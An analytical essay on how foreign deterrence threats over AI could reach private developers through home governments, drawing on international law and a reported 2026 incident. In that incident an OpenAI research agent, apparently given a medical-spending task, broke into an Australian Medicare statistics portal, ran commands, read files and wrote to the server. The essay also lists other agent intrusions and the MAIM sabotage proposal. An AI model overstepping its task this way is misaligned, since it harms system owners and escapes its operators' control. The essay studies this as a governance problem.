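# Whether a threatened state can pass deterrence pressure on to its domestic AI developers

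## A foreign threat, a government and a private laboratory

Deterrence between states usually concerns what governments do. Artificial intelligence complicates this because private companies build the most capable AI systems, and a company may alarm a foreign state by doing something its own government neither ordered nor knew about. Governments and researchers have called for red lines, which are limits that states declare or agree among themselves on what AI systems may do or how anyone may build them. Here, a crossing is a breach of such a limit, the developer is the company that builds and runs the system, and the home government is the one with legal authority over that company. If another state threatens to punish the home government for a crossing, the threat can prevent crossings only if the home government can and will change what the developer does.

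### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an AI agent belonging to the American company OpenAI broke into an Australian government website. An AI agent is a system that carries out many-step tasks on its own, using the web and other software. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and ran it inside the company without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early in the morning of 19 June, Canberra time, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare.

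The portal offers researchers aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies. The agent found that it could send commands to the server through the public query page without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file to the server and read it back. It also obtained both public and non-public statistics. OpenAI later told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or kept a means of regaining access. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive", and it is now public. A Reuters report in TimesLIVE counts at least four Australian government websites among the targets.

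OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. The company told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a Services Australia address for security tips from the public. Staff there found the email the following afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent. Marles had travelled to California in early September to meet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other technology executives about working together on their newest models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*.

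The breach is a useful case because a private company's system entered a foreign government's computers without the company intending it, and that government had to decide whom to pressure. It did not strictly cross a red line, because no red line agreed between states covered what the agent did.

### Where Australia aimed its response

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on 24 September after a telephone call with Altman. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that during the call he expressed Australia's "extreme concern" and complained about the delay. A task force under his department set out to establish whether OpenAI had broken Australian law and where that law had gaps. When it emerged that OpenAI's agents had also entered US government websites, Albanese said it was up to OpenAI to explain the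 breaches, according to FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing*.

Parliament's inquiry into AI held a hearing on 6 October, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the inquiry for the agents' conduct. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that month that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents. They acknowledged that notification was voluntary at the time, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. In reply to a member of the inquiry, the Australian Federal Police said that it "has not received a formal report of crime" and had not opened an investigation.

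On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the incident and accepted all of them. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) describes those most relevant to developers. The reviewers advised the government to consider mandatory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents, including when a system misbehaves without an outside attacker. They proposed legal protection for developers who report early. They also advised departments to explore a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a model does harm and the company that developed it "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm".

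Prosecution was awkward because nobody at OpenAI told the agent to break in, and an offence that requires intent is hard to apply in such a case. A failure-to-prevent offence would deal with this problem because it depends on the company's precautions instead. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator on the same day. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the plan. Developers would have to build security into every stage of their work, alert the government quickly to incidents, allow outside testers and publish their safety plans. The regulator could impose large fines. None of this is law yet. The government intends to bring a bill to parliament in 2027, and the criminal offence is only an option for departments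 to study. OpenAI has paid no penalty for the June breach.

Reports by the Associated Press, Reuters and Information Age between September and December 2026 mention no request from Australia to the US government, whether to investigate OpenAI, restrain it or make amends. The closest Australia came to appealing to other governments was on 21 September, when it joined more than 20 countries in calling for control of the most advanced AI models. The reviewers also recommended closer work with other countries and with the AI companies. Australia may still have made a private diplomatic request, since press reports would not show one and the government has withheld the full review.

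Australia had reasons to go straight to the company. Albanese described the direct consequences as minor, and the United States is an ally whose government already resents Australian rules for technology companies. OpenAI also wants things that Australian authorities can refuse. When the news broke, state authorities had not yet approved its project with the Australian company NextDC, a 612-megawatt data centre in Sydney. The planned standards would bind every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

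But the direct route works only as far as a developer values the Australian market or Australian land, and a company can give up both. A developer with no business in the country may ignore the pressure. The breach also began in an internal run at an American company, where Australian inspectors have no right of entry. The US government has legal authority over OpenAI's offices, staff and computers, so a state that feared something much worse than the loss of some spending statistics would have reason to press Washington. It might also have a legal argument, since states are expected under international law to take reasonable care that private parties under their authority do not harm other states.

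### The chain from threat to AI system

A threat that takes this second route has to pass through five parties in order:

punishing state → home government → regulator → developer → AI system

The punishing state, or group of states, makes the threat and would impose the penalty, such as a tariff or the loss of access to some technology. Preventing an act by threatening to penalise it is called deterrence by punishment. In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), the political scientist Glenn Snyder contrasted this with deterrence by denial, which means making the act unlikely to succeed. Australian officials practised denial when they closed the Medicare portal and moved its data to more secure systems. Unlike denial, punishment works only if someone fears the penalty, and here the threatened government fears it first, although it is the laboratory that has to change its conduct.

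The threat can influence the home government only if that government knows which acts would trigger the penalty. The government must also expect the punishing state to detect a violation, trace it to a developer under the home government's authority, and carry out the penalty. Finally, it must expect to avoid punishment if its companies comply, because otherwise it gains nothing by restraining them. A failure to detect violations can be enough to make the threat ineffective. Australian agencies did not notice the entry into their own portal and learned of it from OpenAI almost three months later. If Australia had threatened a penalty for such intrusions, enforcement would have depended on disclosure by the company responsible, and a heavy penalty would have given that company a reason to stay silent.

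The home government, fearing the penalty, must then issue instructions to its developers and accept the losses that follow. Restraining a leading industry reduces growth, tax revenue and political support, and may let foreign rivals gain ground. "Will" means the government's readiness to accept these losses. Whether the penalty affects the developer directly depends on its form. If the punishing state puts a tariff on the home country's farm exports, farmers lose money and may lobby for a stricter AI policy, but the tariff will affect the AI developer only if the government acts.

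The third link depends on the home government's capacity, meaning its ability to find out what its AI developers are doing and to change it. This requires a regulator, or an equivalent agency, with the legal power to stop or penalise what they do. It also requires money and skilled people, and governments differ widely in both. Alastair MacGibbon, a former cybersecurity adviser to the Australian prime minister, told The Straits Times that Australia's AI Safety Institute had received A$30 million over four years, against about A$120 million a year for its British counterpart. On those figures, the British institute's annual budget is about sixteen times as large. Capacity is separate from will. A government may be able to inspect every large data centre on its soil but prefer not to, or it may badly want to restrain its developers but have nobody who could recognise a dangerous training run.

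The last step happens inside the company, where a developer that fears a penalty must isolate systems more tightly during training, monitor what agents do on the web, and halt runs that go wrong. OpenAI said of the Australian breaches that "our models took actions we did not intend". Marles compared the portal's data to something behind a low fence, which the agent had climbed although nobody had asked it to. Nobody decides to commit a breach of this kind, so a threat can only work by making the developer more careful. Even a careful developer may fail if the techniques for controlling such systems are poor.

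The chain repeatedly runs into what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which a principal relies on an agent that has its own aims and whose actions the principal cannot fully observe. ("Agent" here does not mean an AI agent.) The punishing state relies on the home government to restrain developers, and the home government relies on the developer to take precautions. In the textbook case, the principal hires the agent and can write a contract that rewards the right conduct. Here the developer works for its shareholders, and the home government has to create the incentive by law.

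Pass-through is the share of the home government's expected loss from a crossing that the developer expects to bear itself. For example, suppose a crossing would expose the home country to a 50 per cent chance of a penalty worth $20 billion, so the government's expected loss is $10 billion. If the developer thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the regulator would find it at fault and fine it $500 million, its expected loss is $200 million, and pass-through is 2 per cent.

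Now suppose that better precautions would cut the yearly chance of a crossing from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, at a cost of $100 million a year. The reduction of 8 percentage points is worth $800 million a year to the government (0.08 × $10 billion) but only $16 million to the developer (0.08 × $200 million). The country would gain from the precautions, but the developer, left to itself, would not take them. Pass-through would have to reach 12.5 per cent for the developer to break even. It would then expect to lose $1.25 billion from a crossing, and the precautions would be worth $100 million a year to it (0.08 × $1.25 billion).

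A threat can therefore work with partial pass-through, and with very little if the precautions are cheap. Fines may still be too small to deter companies of this size. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said after the Australian announcement that it was "almost impossible to fine them enough", and argued that the people in charge should be criminally liable. A government can also order the precaution directly and penalise disobedience, without waiting for a crossing. It then doesn't have to match the fine to the foreign penalty, but it has to know which precautions to order and whether the developer has taken them.

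### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The most prominent proposal for deterrence between states over AI, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), relies on a different kind of threat. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described this regime in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They took the name and much of the logic from the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

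Their argument starts from how a state would respond to a rival seeking sole dominance through AI. A rival that succeeded could dictate terms, and one that lost control of its own system might harm everyone. Either prospect gives the state a motive to sabotage the project before it is finished, using anything from covert cyberattacks on training runs to physical strikes on data centres. Because large AI projects are hard to hide and easy to damage, each state that knows this has a reason not to seek such dominance, and so to hold back AI development at home. The three men presented MAIM partly as a description of the AI superpowers' existing position, and partly as an arrangement for governments to stabilise by making the steps of escalation clear and building data centres away from cities.

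Sabotage threatens a developer directly, because a strike on a data centre destroys its property. The developer therefore has something to fear even if its government does nothing. Much of the effect is also denial, since wrecking a project stops it regardless of what its owners intended. But one act of sabotage only delays the project. The company can rebuild, or move the work somewhere better protected, unless its government forbids it. A threatened government can instead guard the data centres and help the company finish sooner. MAIM works only if governments find restraint more attractive than that, and then impose restraint on companies that have spent heavily expecting to go ahead.

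Soon after the proposal appeared, the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, assessed it in *Refining MAIM* (2025). The team compared the proposal with the ordinary requirements of deterrence and judged that it fell short as written. One objection was that the trigger, a bid for dominance, is hard to identify, and that AI progress may carry a project from tolerable to unstoppable before rivals agree on what they are seeing. The team wanted clearer lines, drawn earlier in development.

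Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argued that deterrence has never required perfectly clear red lines or perfect intelligence about the other side, and that states can reduce the uncertainty by talking to each other. They also pointed to a more recognisable step for states to deter, a closed loop in which AI systems carry out the research that produces better AI systems, largely without people.

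The reply is plausible for heads of government, since a leader who does not know exactly what a rival will tolerate may well stop short of the limit. The MIRI team's objection is stronger when a government has to regulate developers. A regulator cannot enforce an instruction not to alarm a foreign power. It needs a rule that inspectors can check and that a company's lawyers cannot argue away, such as a ceiling on computing power or a ban on running the closed loop without approval. If the limit is vague, a developer can insist that its own project is permitted.

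MAIM is also designed to deter bids for dominance, which are large projects that take months, occupy visible buildings and follow from decisions by people who could decide otherwise. The agent in the Medicare portal acted in one run among billions, and OpenAI itself did not record what had happened until almost two months later. No rival could have sabotaged that run in time, and no official in Washington could have ordered it stopped. A threat to the home government can prevent crossings of this sort only by leading the developer, beforehand, to apply precautions to every run.

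## When international law makes a government answer for a company

International law normally treats a company as separate from the state in which it operates, so harm a company does abroad does not by itself give one state a claim against another. A claim can arise in two ways. Under attribution, the company's act legally counts as the state's own. Under due diligence, the state is responsible for failing to take reasonable steps to stop private parties under its authority from harming others.

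The starting point for both is a set of 59 articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted in August 2001. Under Article 2 in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state commits a wrongful act when an action or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. States have never turned the Articles into a treaty, but Verfassungsblog (2024), an academic forum on constitutional law, describes most of them as reflecting customary law, which binds states because they follow it in practice and regard it as obligatory. DFAT's *Case studies on the application of international law in cyberspace*, a paper from Australia's foreign ministry, takes much the same view of the rules on attribution.

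### Acts that count as the state's own

Under Article 4, a state is responsible for the actions of its organs. These include ministries, courts, armed forces, local authorities and any other body that domestic law treats as an organ of the state. If the US Department of Defense ran a developer's model and the model broke into a foreign network, the break-in would count as an act of the United States. But OpenAI is a private company, and no American law makes it part of the government. Article 4 therefore does not apply when OpenAI runs a model for its own research, as it did in the Medicare case.

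Article 5 covers companies that domestic law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a private firm that runs a prison. The state answers for an act only if the company was exercising that authority at the time. A developer might qualify if a statute allowed its system to decide visa applications. Article 7 would then make the state answer even for acts that exceeded the company's instructions, which matters for AI systems that depart from theirs. Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, relies on Article 7 to argue that states remain responsible when the AI systems they deploy behave unexpectedly. His argument does not extend to a laboratory training and testing its own models, because that is commercial work, and permission to do it is not a delegation of public power.

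For a company close to its government, Article 8 is the more likely basis. It applies when a person or group acts "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" the state in carrying out the conduct. How much control this requires was a central dispute in *Nicaragua v. United States*. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, decided the case in 1986. The United States had supported the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. According to the International Law Commission's (2001) commentary, the Court held the United States responsible for its own support. It found that a general situation of dependence and support was not enough to attribute the contras' acts to the United States, and did so only in individual instances where the United States had actually taken part and given directions.

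Appeal judges at the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal later used a looser test, "overall control" of an armed group, but even that test required a state to do more than finance and equip the group. In 2007, the ICJ declined to adopt the looser test for state responsibility.

A developer can depend on its government for land, electricity, advanced chips and military contracts without meeting either test. State ownership is not enough on its own, since the Commission's full commentary ordinarily treats a state-owned company as separate from the state. The government would have to direct the operation in which the crossing happened, for example by ordering a training run above an agreed ceiling on computing power. An agent that breaks into a portal on its own initiative falls far short of this standard, because not even the company instructed it to.

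Under Article 11, a government can also become responsible for private conduct afterwards, if it "acknowledges and adopts" that conduct as its own. For example, militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979. The ICJ found in 1980 that they had not acted for the Iranian state at first, but it treated the occupation as an act of Iran from the point when Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed it and announced that it would continue. A home government would come close to this if it took over a system that a developer had built in breach of a red line and kept it running. Declining to condemn the company would not be enough.

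Taken alone, the rules of attribution give governments a reason not to involve themselves in a laboratory's work. A state becomes answerable for the laboratory's riskiest work if an official directs it, so officials can avoid attribution by never asking about the work. The duty of due diligence weakens this incentive, because a state can breach that duty by failing to ask.

### The duty to take reasonable care

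A state's failure to act can be wrongful only if the state had an obligation to act. CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, makes this point about cyberspace in *Scenario 07*, its legal analysis of leaked hacking tools. Courts and arbitrators have worked out what an obligation to act requires over about 150 years, often in disputes that began with a private company.

During the American Civil War, a shipyard near Liverpool built the *Alabama* for the Confederacy. American diplomats warned the British government what the ship was for, but officials moved too slowly and it sailed in July 1862. It captured more than 60 ships. In 1872 arbitrators in Geneva ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million for the damage by the *Alabama* and two other raiders. Britain and the United States had agreed that a neutral state must use due diligence to stop such ships leaving its ports, and the arbitrators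 held that this diligence must be in proportion to the risk. They also rejected Britain's argument that its laws had given officials too little power to act. By the same reasoning, a home government could not excuse a crossing by showing that its legislature had never authorized anyone to inspect AI laboratories.

In this dispute, American pressure on the British government also reached a private firm. In 1863 the same shipyard was building two armoured warships for the Confederacy. The American minister in London, Charles Francis Adams, told the foreign secretary that letting them sail would mean war. The foreign secretary had already ordered officials to detain the ships two days earlier, after months of American protests, and the government later bought both for the Royal Navy. Parliament passed a stronger law in 1870. Britain could stop the ships because they sat in a known dock for months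 and because it was willing to pay for them.

A later arbitration turned a state's duty into detailed operating rules for a company. Fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, had damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. In 1941, the arbitrators held in their final award that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another state. They limited the smelter's emissions according to season and weather, and required instruments to record the emissions. *Trail Smelter* is weaker evidence on due diligence, because Canada had agreed beforehand to pay for any damage the arbitrators found.

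In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the ICJ held Albania responsible after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove that Albania had laid the mines, but the Court found that nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge, and Albania had given no warning. The Court held that every state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. It allowed Britain to rely on inference to show that Albania knew, because an outside state can't easily collect evidence in territory that another state controls, though that control did not by itself prove knowledge. A state that suspects a foreign AI laboratory has the same difficulty, because the company holds the records of what its systems did.

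In the Tehran case, Iran was already in breach before it adopted the occupation, because its authorities knew the embassy needed protection, had the means to provide it, and did nothing. A government that lacked the means would have had a better defence.

*Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010) extended the duty from stopping a known danger to supervising an industry. Argentina objected to mills that private European companies had planned on Uruguay's side of a shared river. The Court held that a state must adopt suitable rules, enforce them vigilantly, and monitor public and private operators. If a project may do significant harm across a border, the state must also have the project's effects assessed in advance. Uruguay had failed to notify Argentina properly, but Argentina did not prove harmful pollution, and the only mill that had been built stayed open.

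The closest legal parallel to an AI developer and its home government may be deep-sea mining. A private company may mine the international seabed only if a state sponsors it. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that the sponsor must use its best efforts to make the company comply, through legislation and enforcement as well as a contract. The care required can change as knowledge improves, and riskier activities require more. The judges also held rich and poor sponsors to the same general standard, so that companies would not gather in the least demanding states. The full tribunal took a similar approach in 2015 to states whose vessels fish in other countries' waters.

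A sponsoring state that has taken all the measures it should is not liable for damage its company causes, even if nobody else can pay for the damage. The judges recognised this gap and suggested that states might create a fund to fill it. But their opinion rested on a treaty that gives sponsors specific duties, and no comparable treaty covers states that host AI developers.

The ICJ's climate opinion of July 2025 relied on customary law as well as treaties. The Court advised that a state may be responsible if it fails to take the regulatory and legislative measures needed to limit emissions by private actors under its jurisdiction. The wrongful act is then the government's failure to regulate, so a claimant does not have to attribute the companies' emissions to the state. The opinion is not binding, and it concerns a danger that governments had read about in scientific reports for decades.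 But it is the Court's clearest statement that a state can break international law by failing to act on private industry.

### Why the law rewards care and not results

Due diligence is an obligation of conduct, so a government that takes reasonable care has not broken the law even if a company crosses the line anyway. Under strict liability, the government would have to pay regardless of the care it took.

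The difference affects what a threatened government would do. In the earlier example, a government expects to lose $10 billion if a crossing occurs, and precautions costing $100 million a year cut the yearly chance of one from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. Suppose due diligence requires exactly these precautions, and other states penalise the government only when the legal rule allows it.

| Legal rule | Expected yearly cost without precautions | Expected yearly cost with precautions | Gain from precautions |
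|---|---|---|---|
| Due diligence | $1 billion | $100 million | $900 million |
| Strict liability | $1 billion | $300 million | $700 million |

Due diligence gives the government a stronger reason to take the required precautions than strict liability does, because taking them removes the penalty. Under strict liability, the government would still expect to lose $200 million a year from the remaining risk (0.02 × $10 billion). But due diligence gives it no reason to do more than the standard requires. If a further measure costing $50 million a year would halve the remaining risk, it would save the government $100 million a year under strict liability but nothing under due diligence if the government had already met the standard. Strict liability also makes the government count the remaining risk when it decides whether to allow a project.

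Due diligence has this advantage only if other states can tell a careful government from a careless one. Excusing both would remove the incentive to take care, and penalising both would turn the rule into strict liability in practice.

Under Article 14, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs. A government that fails to supervise its AI developers for years may therefore not breach such a duty until one of them causes harm. A state can breach a procedural duty before any harm occurs, as Uruguay did when it failed to notify Argentina. If a red-lines treaty required governments to license large training runs, inspect laboratories and report incidents, other states could object to a missed inspection before anything went wrong.

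States seldom accept strict liability towards each other, although they have done so for damage that space objects cause on the ground. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) considers strict liability and shared compensation funds for cross-border AI harm. Tran argues that victims are at a disadvantage because fault is hard to prove when a system is opaque and many companies had a part in it. Tran thinks rivalry over AI makes agreement on such a scheme unlikely. The general law would allow one, because under Article 55 special rules that states adopt among themselves override the general ones. A treaty could make each government answer for every crossing by its companies, but governments with large AI industries would have the most to lose by signing it.

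### What another state may do in response

When a home government is in breach, another state may respond with countermeasures. These are acts that would normally break an obligation towards that government, such as suspending the tariff limits in a trade agreement, but the earlier breach excuses them. The conditions on countermeasures in the Centre for International Law's text of the Articles make them poorly suited to deterrence by punishment.

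Under Article 49, an injured state may take countermeasures only to induce the responsible state to meet its obligations, not to punish it. The injured state must choose reversible measures as far as possible, and must end them once the other state has complied. The obligations include stopping the wrongful act, repairing the damage and, where circumstances require, guaranteeing that the act will not happen again. Demanding such a guarantee could be useful against a home government, which might meet the demand by promising to supervise its laboratories. A threat to keep a tariff for ten years as a lesson to others would not meet these conditions.

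The injured state must first call on the other government to comply, notify it of the planned measures and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights. Its response must be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the breach. The Medicare breach exposed some program files and statistics, so it could justify only a modest response even if the United States had been at fault. A commensurate response would be harder to judge for a forbidden training run that did no damage, since the injury so far might be slight even if the danger was great.

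Usually only the injured state may take countermeasures. Under Article 48, other states can demand that the breach stop if the obligation protects a collective interest, as a treaty on AI red lines presumably would. Article 54 leaves open whether those states may also take countermeasures. In 2019 Estonia's president argued that they may do so to help an ally injured by cyber operations, while France took the opposite view.

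Countermeasures may not involve force, which rules out the physical strikes on data centres envisaged in MAIM. A state could justify a strike only on other grounds, chiefly self-defence against an armed attack. Some governments extend that right to attacks by private groups when the state they operate from is "unwilling or unable" to stop them, a controversial doctrine described in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* (Terranova, 2023). But a rival's training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Covert cyber sabotage that falls short of force might qualify as a countermeasure, but its secrecy conflicts with the duty to give notice. Britain has argued since 2018 that a state need not always give notice before responding to a covert cyber operation.

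These limits do not apply to retorsion, which means unfriendly acts that break no legal obligation. A state may withhold voluntary aid, refuse visas or stop selling chips it never promised to supply, without showing that anyone broke the law. It can respond this way to the crossing of a red line no matter how careful the home government was. Retorsion is also the main lawful response when the red line is only a declaration by the punishing state, because one government's declaration does not bind another, and under Article 13 a state can breach only an obligation that already binds it.

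### Applying the law to AI developers

International lawyers broadly agree that an independent laboratory's conduct will rarely be attributable to a state, and most look to due diligence instead. Staff of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and researchers together, take this position in *Governing AI Agents Globally*, published by Just Security. They do not regard an AI agent's actions as directly attributable to a state, but they write that international law "arguably" requires states to exercise care when they allow the development and use of AI agents in their territory. In their view, the duty covers malfunctions as well as misuse, and harm to foreign companies and individuals as well as to states.

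In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden make the more ambitious argument that states already have an obligation to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They start from the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delay when the harm could be grave and irreversible. They connect this to the right to life in human rights treaties. Those treaties do not bind companies directly, but the bodies that apply them have required governments to protect people from private and natural dangers. The European Court of Human Rights has required states to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities. The professors would extend the same approach to AI, including its effects abroad.

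If they are right, a government could be in breach before any crossing. They cite the UN Human Rights Committee's position that a state may violate the right to life even when a threat causes no death. Such an early breach would remove the timing problem under Article 14, and other states could object to the lack of regulation itself.

The argument has weak points. Lawyers still dispute the legal status of the precautionary principle, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge. They favour requiring developers to show that their systems are safe, but accept that this reading of the principle lacks enough international support. In *Pulp Mills*, the ICJ declined to reverse the burden of proof. They also rely on a case in which Torres Strait Islanders complained to the Human Rights Committee about Australia's climate policy. The Committee considered dangers 10 to 15 years away, but most of its members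 found no violation of the right to life. Extending the duty to people abroad is also contested. The United States has long denied that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights applies outside its territory, and in 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to let young Portuguese applicants bring a climate case against 32 other states.

Lawyers also disagree about how far an AI system's unpredictability should excuse a state. The Just Security piece warns that state responsibility usually covers foreseeable harm, and that agents may do things nobody foresaw. Marques, writing about systems that states themselves deploy, argues that deploying an unpredictable system makes some unintended harm foreseeable, and that courts should look at effects and causes rather than intent.

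The events of 2026 support his position, at least for the future. Tsvetelina van Benthem lists the year's known incidents in *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* (2026), published on *EJIL: Talk!*, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in the spring and broke into the software company Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic reported its fourth incident in September. News of the Australian breach followed later that month. The American government could plausibly have called such behaviour unforeseen when OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal in June, but after September no government with a large AI industry could easily make that claim.

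Van Benthem asks whether a state can violate another's sovereignty by accident. She imagines a state whose defensive AI system interferes with another country without the knowledge of the people who deployed it. If a violation requires intent, the state would have a defence. She notes that the incidents so far have involved companies, or companies and governments, rather than two states. The sovereignty rule she examines binds states, not companies, so her question arises for a private developer only after its conduct has been attributed to a state. But the question also affects due diligence, because if an unintended intrusion could never violate a state's rights, a home government could argue that it had no violation to prevent.

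She assumes for her analysis that sovereignty is a binding rule in cyberspace, but acknowledges that states dispute this. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, explains the dispute as a trade-off, because a binding rule protects a state from foreign intrusions but also restricts its own cyber operations abroad.

### Whether due diligence binds states online

States also disagree about whether international law requires due diligence in cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed, as a voluntary norm, that states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts" through digital technology. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan have since treated due diligence as a legal duty. Israel, New Zealand and the United Kingdom said in 2020 and 2021 that they were not convinced such a duty had become customary law. The United States,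 where many of the leading AI developers are based, has not endorsed one as binding.

Those who accept the duty see no reason to exempt computers from a general principle that has covered warships, smelters and mines. Sceptics reply that customary law needs consistent state practice, and that governments would probably not have called the norm voluntary if they already considered it law. Some also fear that a duty to control what leaves national networks would justify mass surveillance. *From Compute to Coercion*, a paper on using cloud companies to control dangerous AI, avoids taking sides by applying due diligence only "where applicable". It proposes that governments carry out the duty by requiring computing providers to identify customers, keep records and suspend high-risk work. The providers would owe no duty under international law.

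Even a state that accepts the duty may understand it narrowly. Australia's published position is that a state should take reasonable steps when it knows of a wrongful act from its territory and can end it. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but unofficial statement of the law on cyber operations, records the view of most of its experts that states have no general duty to take preventive measures against operations that have not yet begun.

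On this narrow view, Australia would have had little claim against Washington over the Medicare breach, because even OpenAI had not noticed it at the time. Under the standard in *Pulp Mills*, the question would instead be whether the US government had rules for such runs before June and whether anyone was enforcing them.

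## How a threatened government decides how hard to press its companies

A government that expects a foreign penalty, whether or not it has broken international law, has to decide whether restraining its companies would harm it less than the penalty would. The developer decides separately and usually has much less to lose, because it fears only what its own government may do to it. A simple model of the two decisions helps to distinguish cases in which a larger foreign threat would help from those in which it would not.

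### The government's decision and the developer's

Suppose a government is considering a rule that would make AI developers take some precaution. It gains from the rule if

q × Δp × S > C

S is the foreign penalty, and q is the chance that a crossing triggers it. Δp is how much the rule lowers the yearly chance of a crossing. C is the government's yearly loss from the rule, including inspectors' salaries, lost tax revenue and lost political support.

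Without such a rule, a developer takes a precaution costing k a year only if

d × Δp × F > k

F is the domestic penalty for a crossing, and d is the chance that the developer incurs it after a crossing.

The following figures are invented. A crossing has a 50 per cent chance of bringing the foreign penalty of $40 billion, so the government's expected loss from a crossing is $20 billion. A precaution would cut the yearly chance of a crossing from 10 per cent to 4 per cent, which would reduce the government's expected loss by $1.2 billion a year (0.06 × $20 billion). Requiring the precaution would cost the government $300 million a year, so the rule is well worth having.

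The precaution would cost the developer $100 million a year. After a crossing, the developer would have a 30 per cent chance of being fined $1 billion, which is an expected loss of $300 million. The precaution would save it only $18 million a year (0.06 × $300 million), so it refuses.

Pass-through in this example is

(d × F) / (q × S) = $0.3 billion / $20 billion = 1.5 per cent

The developer would break even if it expected to lose about $1.67 billion from a crossing ($100 million / 0.06), which is a pass-through of 8.3 per cent. With the same 30 per cent chance of a fine, the fine would have to be about $5.6 billion to produce that expected loss.

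The government and the developer may have other reasons to prevent a crossing, in which case the foreign threat only has to provide the rest of the incentive. If a crossing would also do $10 billion of damage in the home country, the precaution is worth $1.8 billion a year to the government instead of $1.2 billion. A developer that expected to lose another $1.37 billion in business from a crossing would take the precaution without a larger fine.

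The model also assumes that the punishing state never penalises a government whose companies have complied. If the government sees a 10 per cent chance of the penalty even in a year without a crossing, q in the formula becomes 0.5 − 0.1, and the expected saving from the precaution falls to $960 million a year.

The sums simplify any real decision. Nobody can estimate the chance of a crossing to within a few percentage points, and a developer probably has a better idea of it than its government. Ministers also don't weigh a penalty by its cost to the economy alone. The law professors Posner and Sykes (2006), in *An Economic Analysis of State and Individual Responsibility under International Law*, expect voters to take little notice of most international violations. They still expect penalties to influence elected governments, because compensation uses up money that politicians want to spend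 at home, and trade sanctions hurt domestic industries that then lobby for relief. S is therefore better understood as the political loss that ministers expect, so a tariff on a small industry in a marginal constituency could count for more than its dollar value.

### When a larger threat helps

The example can fail because the government lacks either capacity or will. In the table, low capacity means inspectors can't tell which developers are complying, so the rule cuts the chance of a crossing by only one percentage point. Low will means the rule works well but costs the government $5 billion a year, perhaps because it expects a leading developer to move abroad.

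| Case | Yearly saving from the rule | Yearly cost of the rule | Foreign penalty needed for adoption | Yearly chance of a crossing under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $1.2 billion | $0.3 billion | over $10 billion | 4 per cent |
| Low capacity | $0.2 billion | $0.3 billion | over $60 billion | 9 per cent |
| Low will | $1.2 billion | $5 billion | over about $167 billion | 4 per cent |

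A penalty above $60 billion would persuade the low-capacity government to adopt the rule, but the chance of a crossing would fall only from 10 per cent to 9 because the government could not enforce it. The government would still expect to lose about $2.7 billion a year to foreign penalties. Better inspectors would improve safety far more than a larger penalty would.

If only will is lacking, a larger threat could in principle achieve the full reduction to 4 per cent. But the threatened government may think a $167 billion penalty less likely to follow, because a tariff of that size would also hurt the state that imposed it. If q fell from 50 to 25 per cent, the rule would save only about $2.5 billion a year, half of what it costs.

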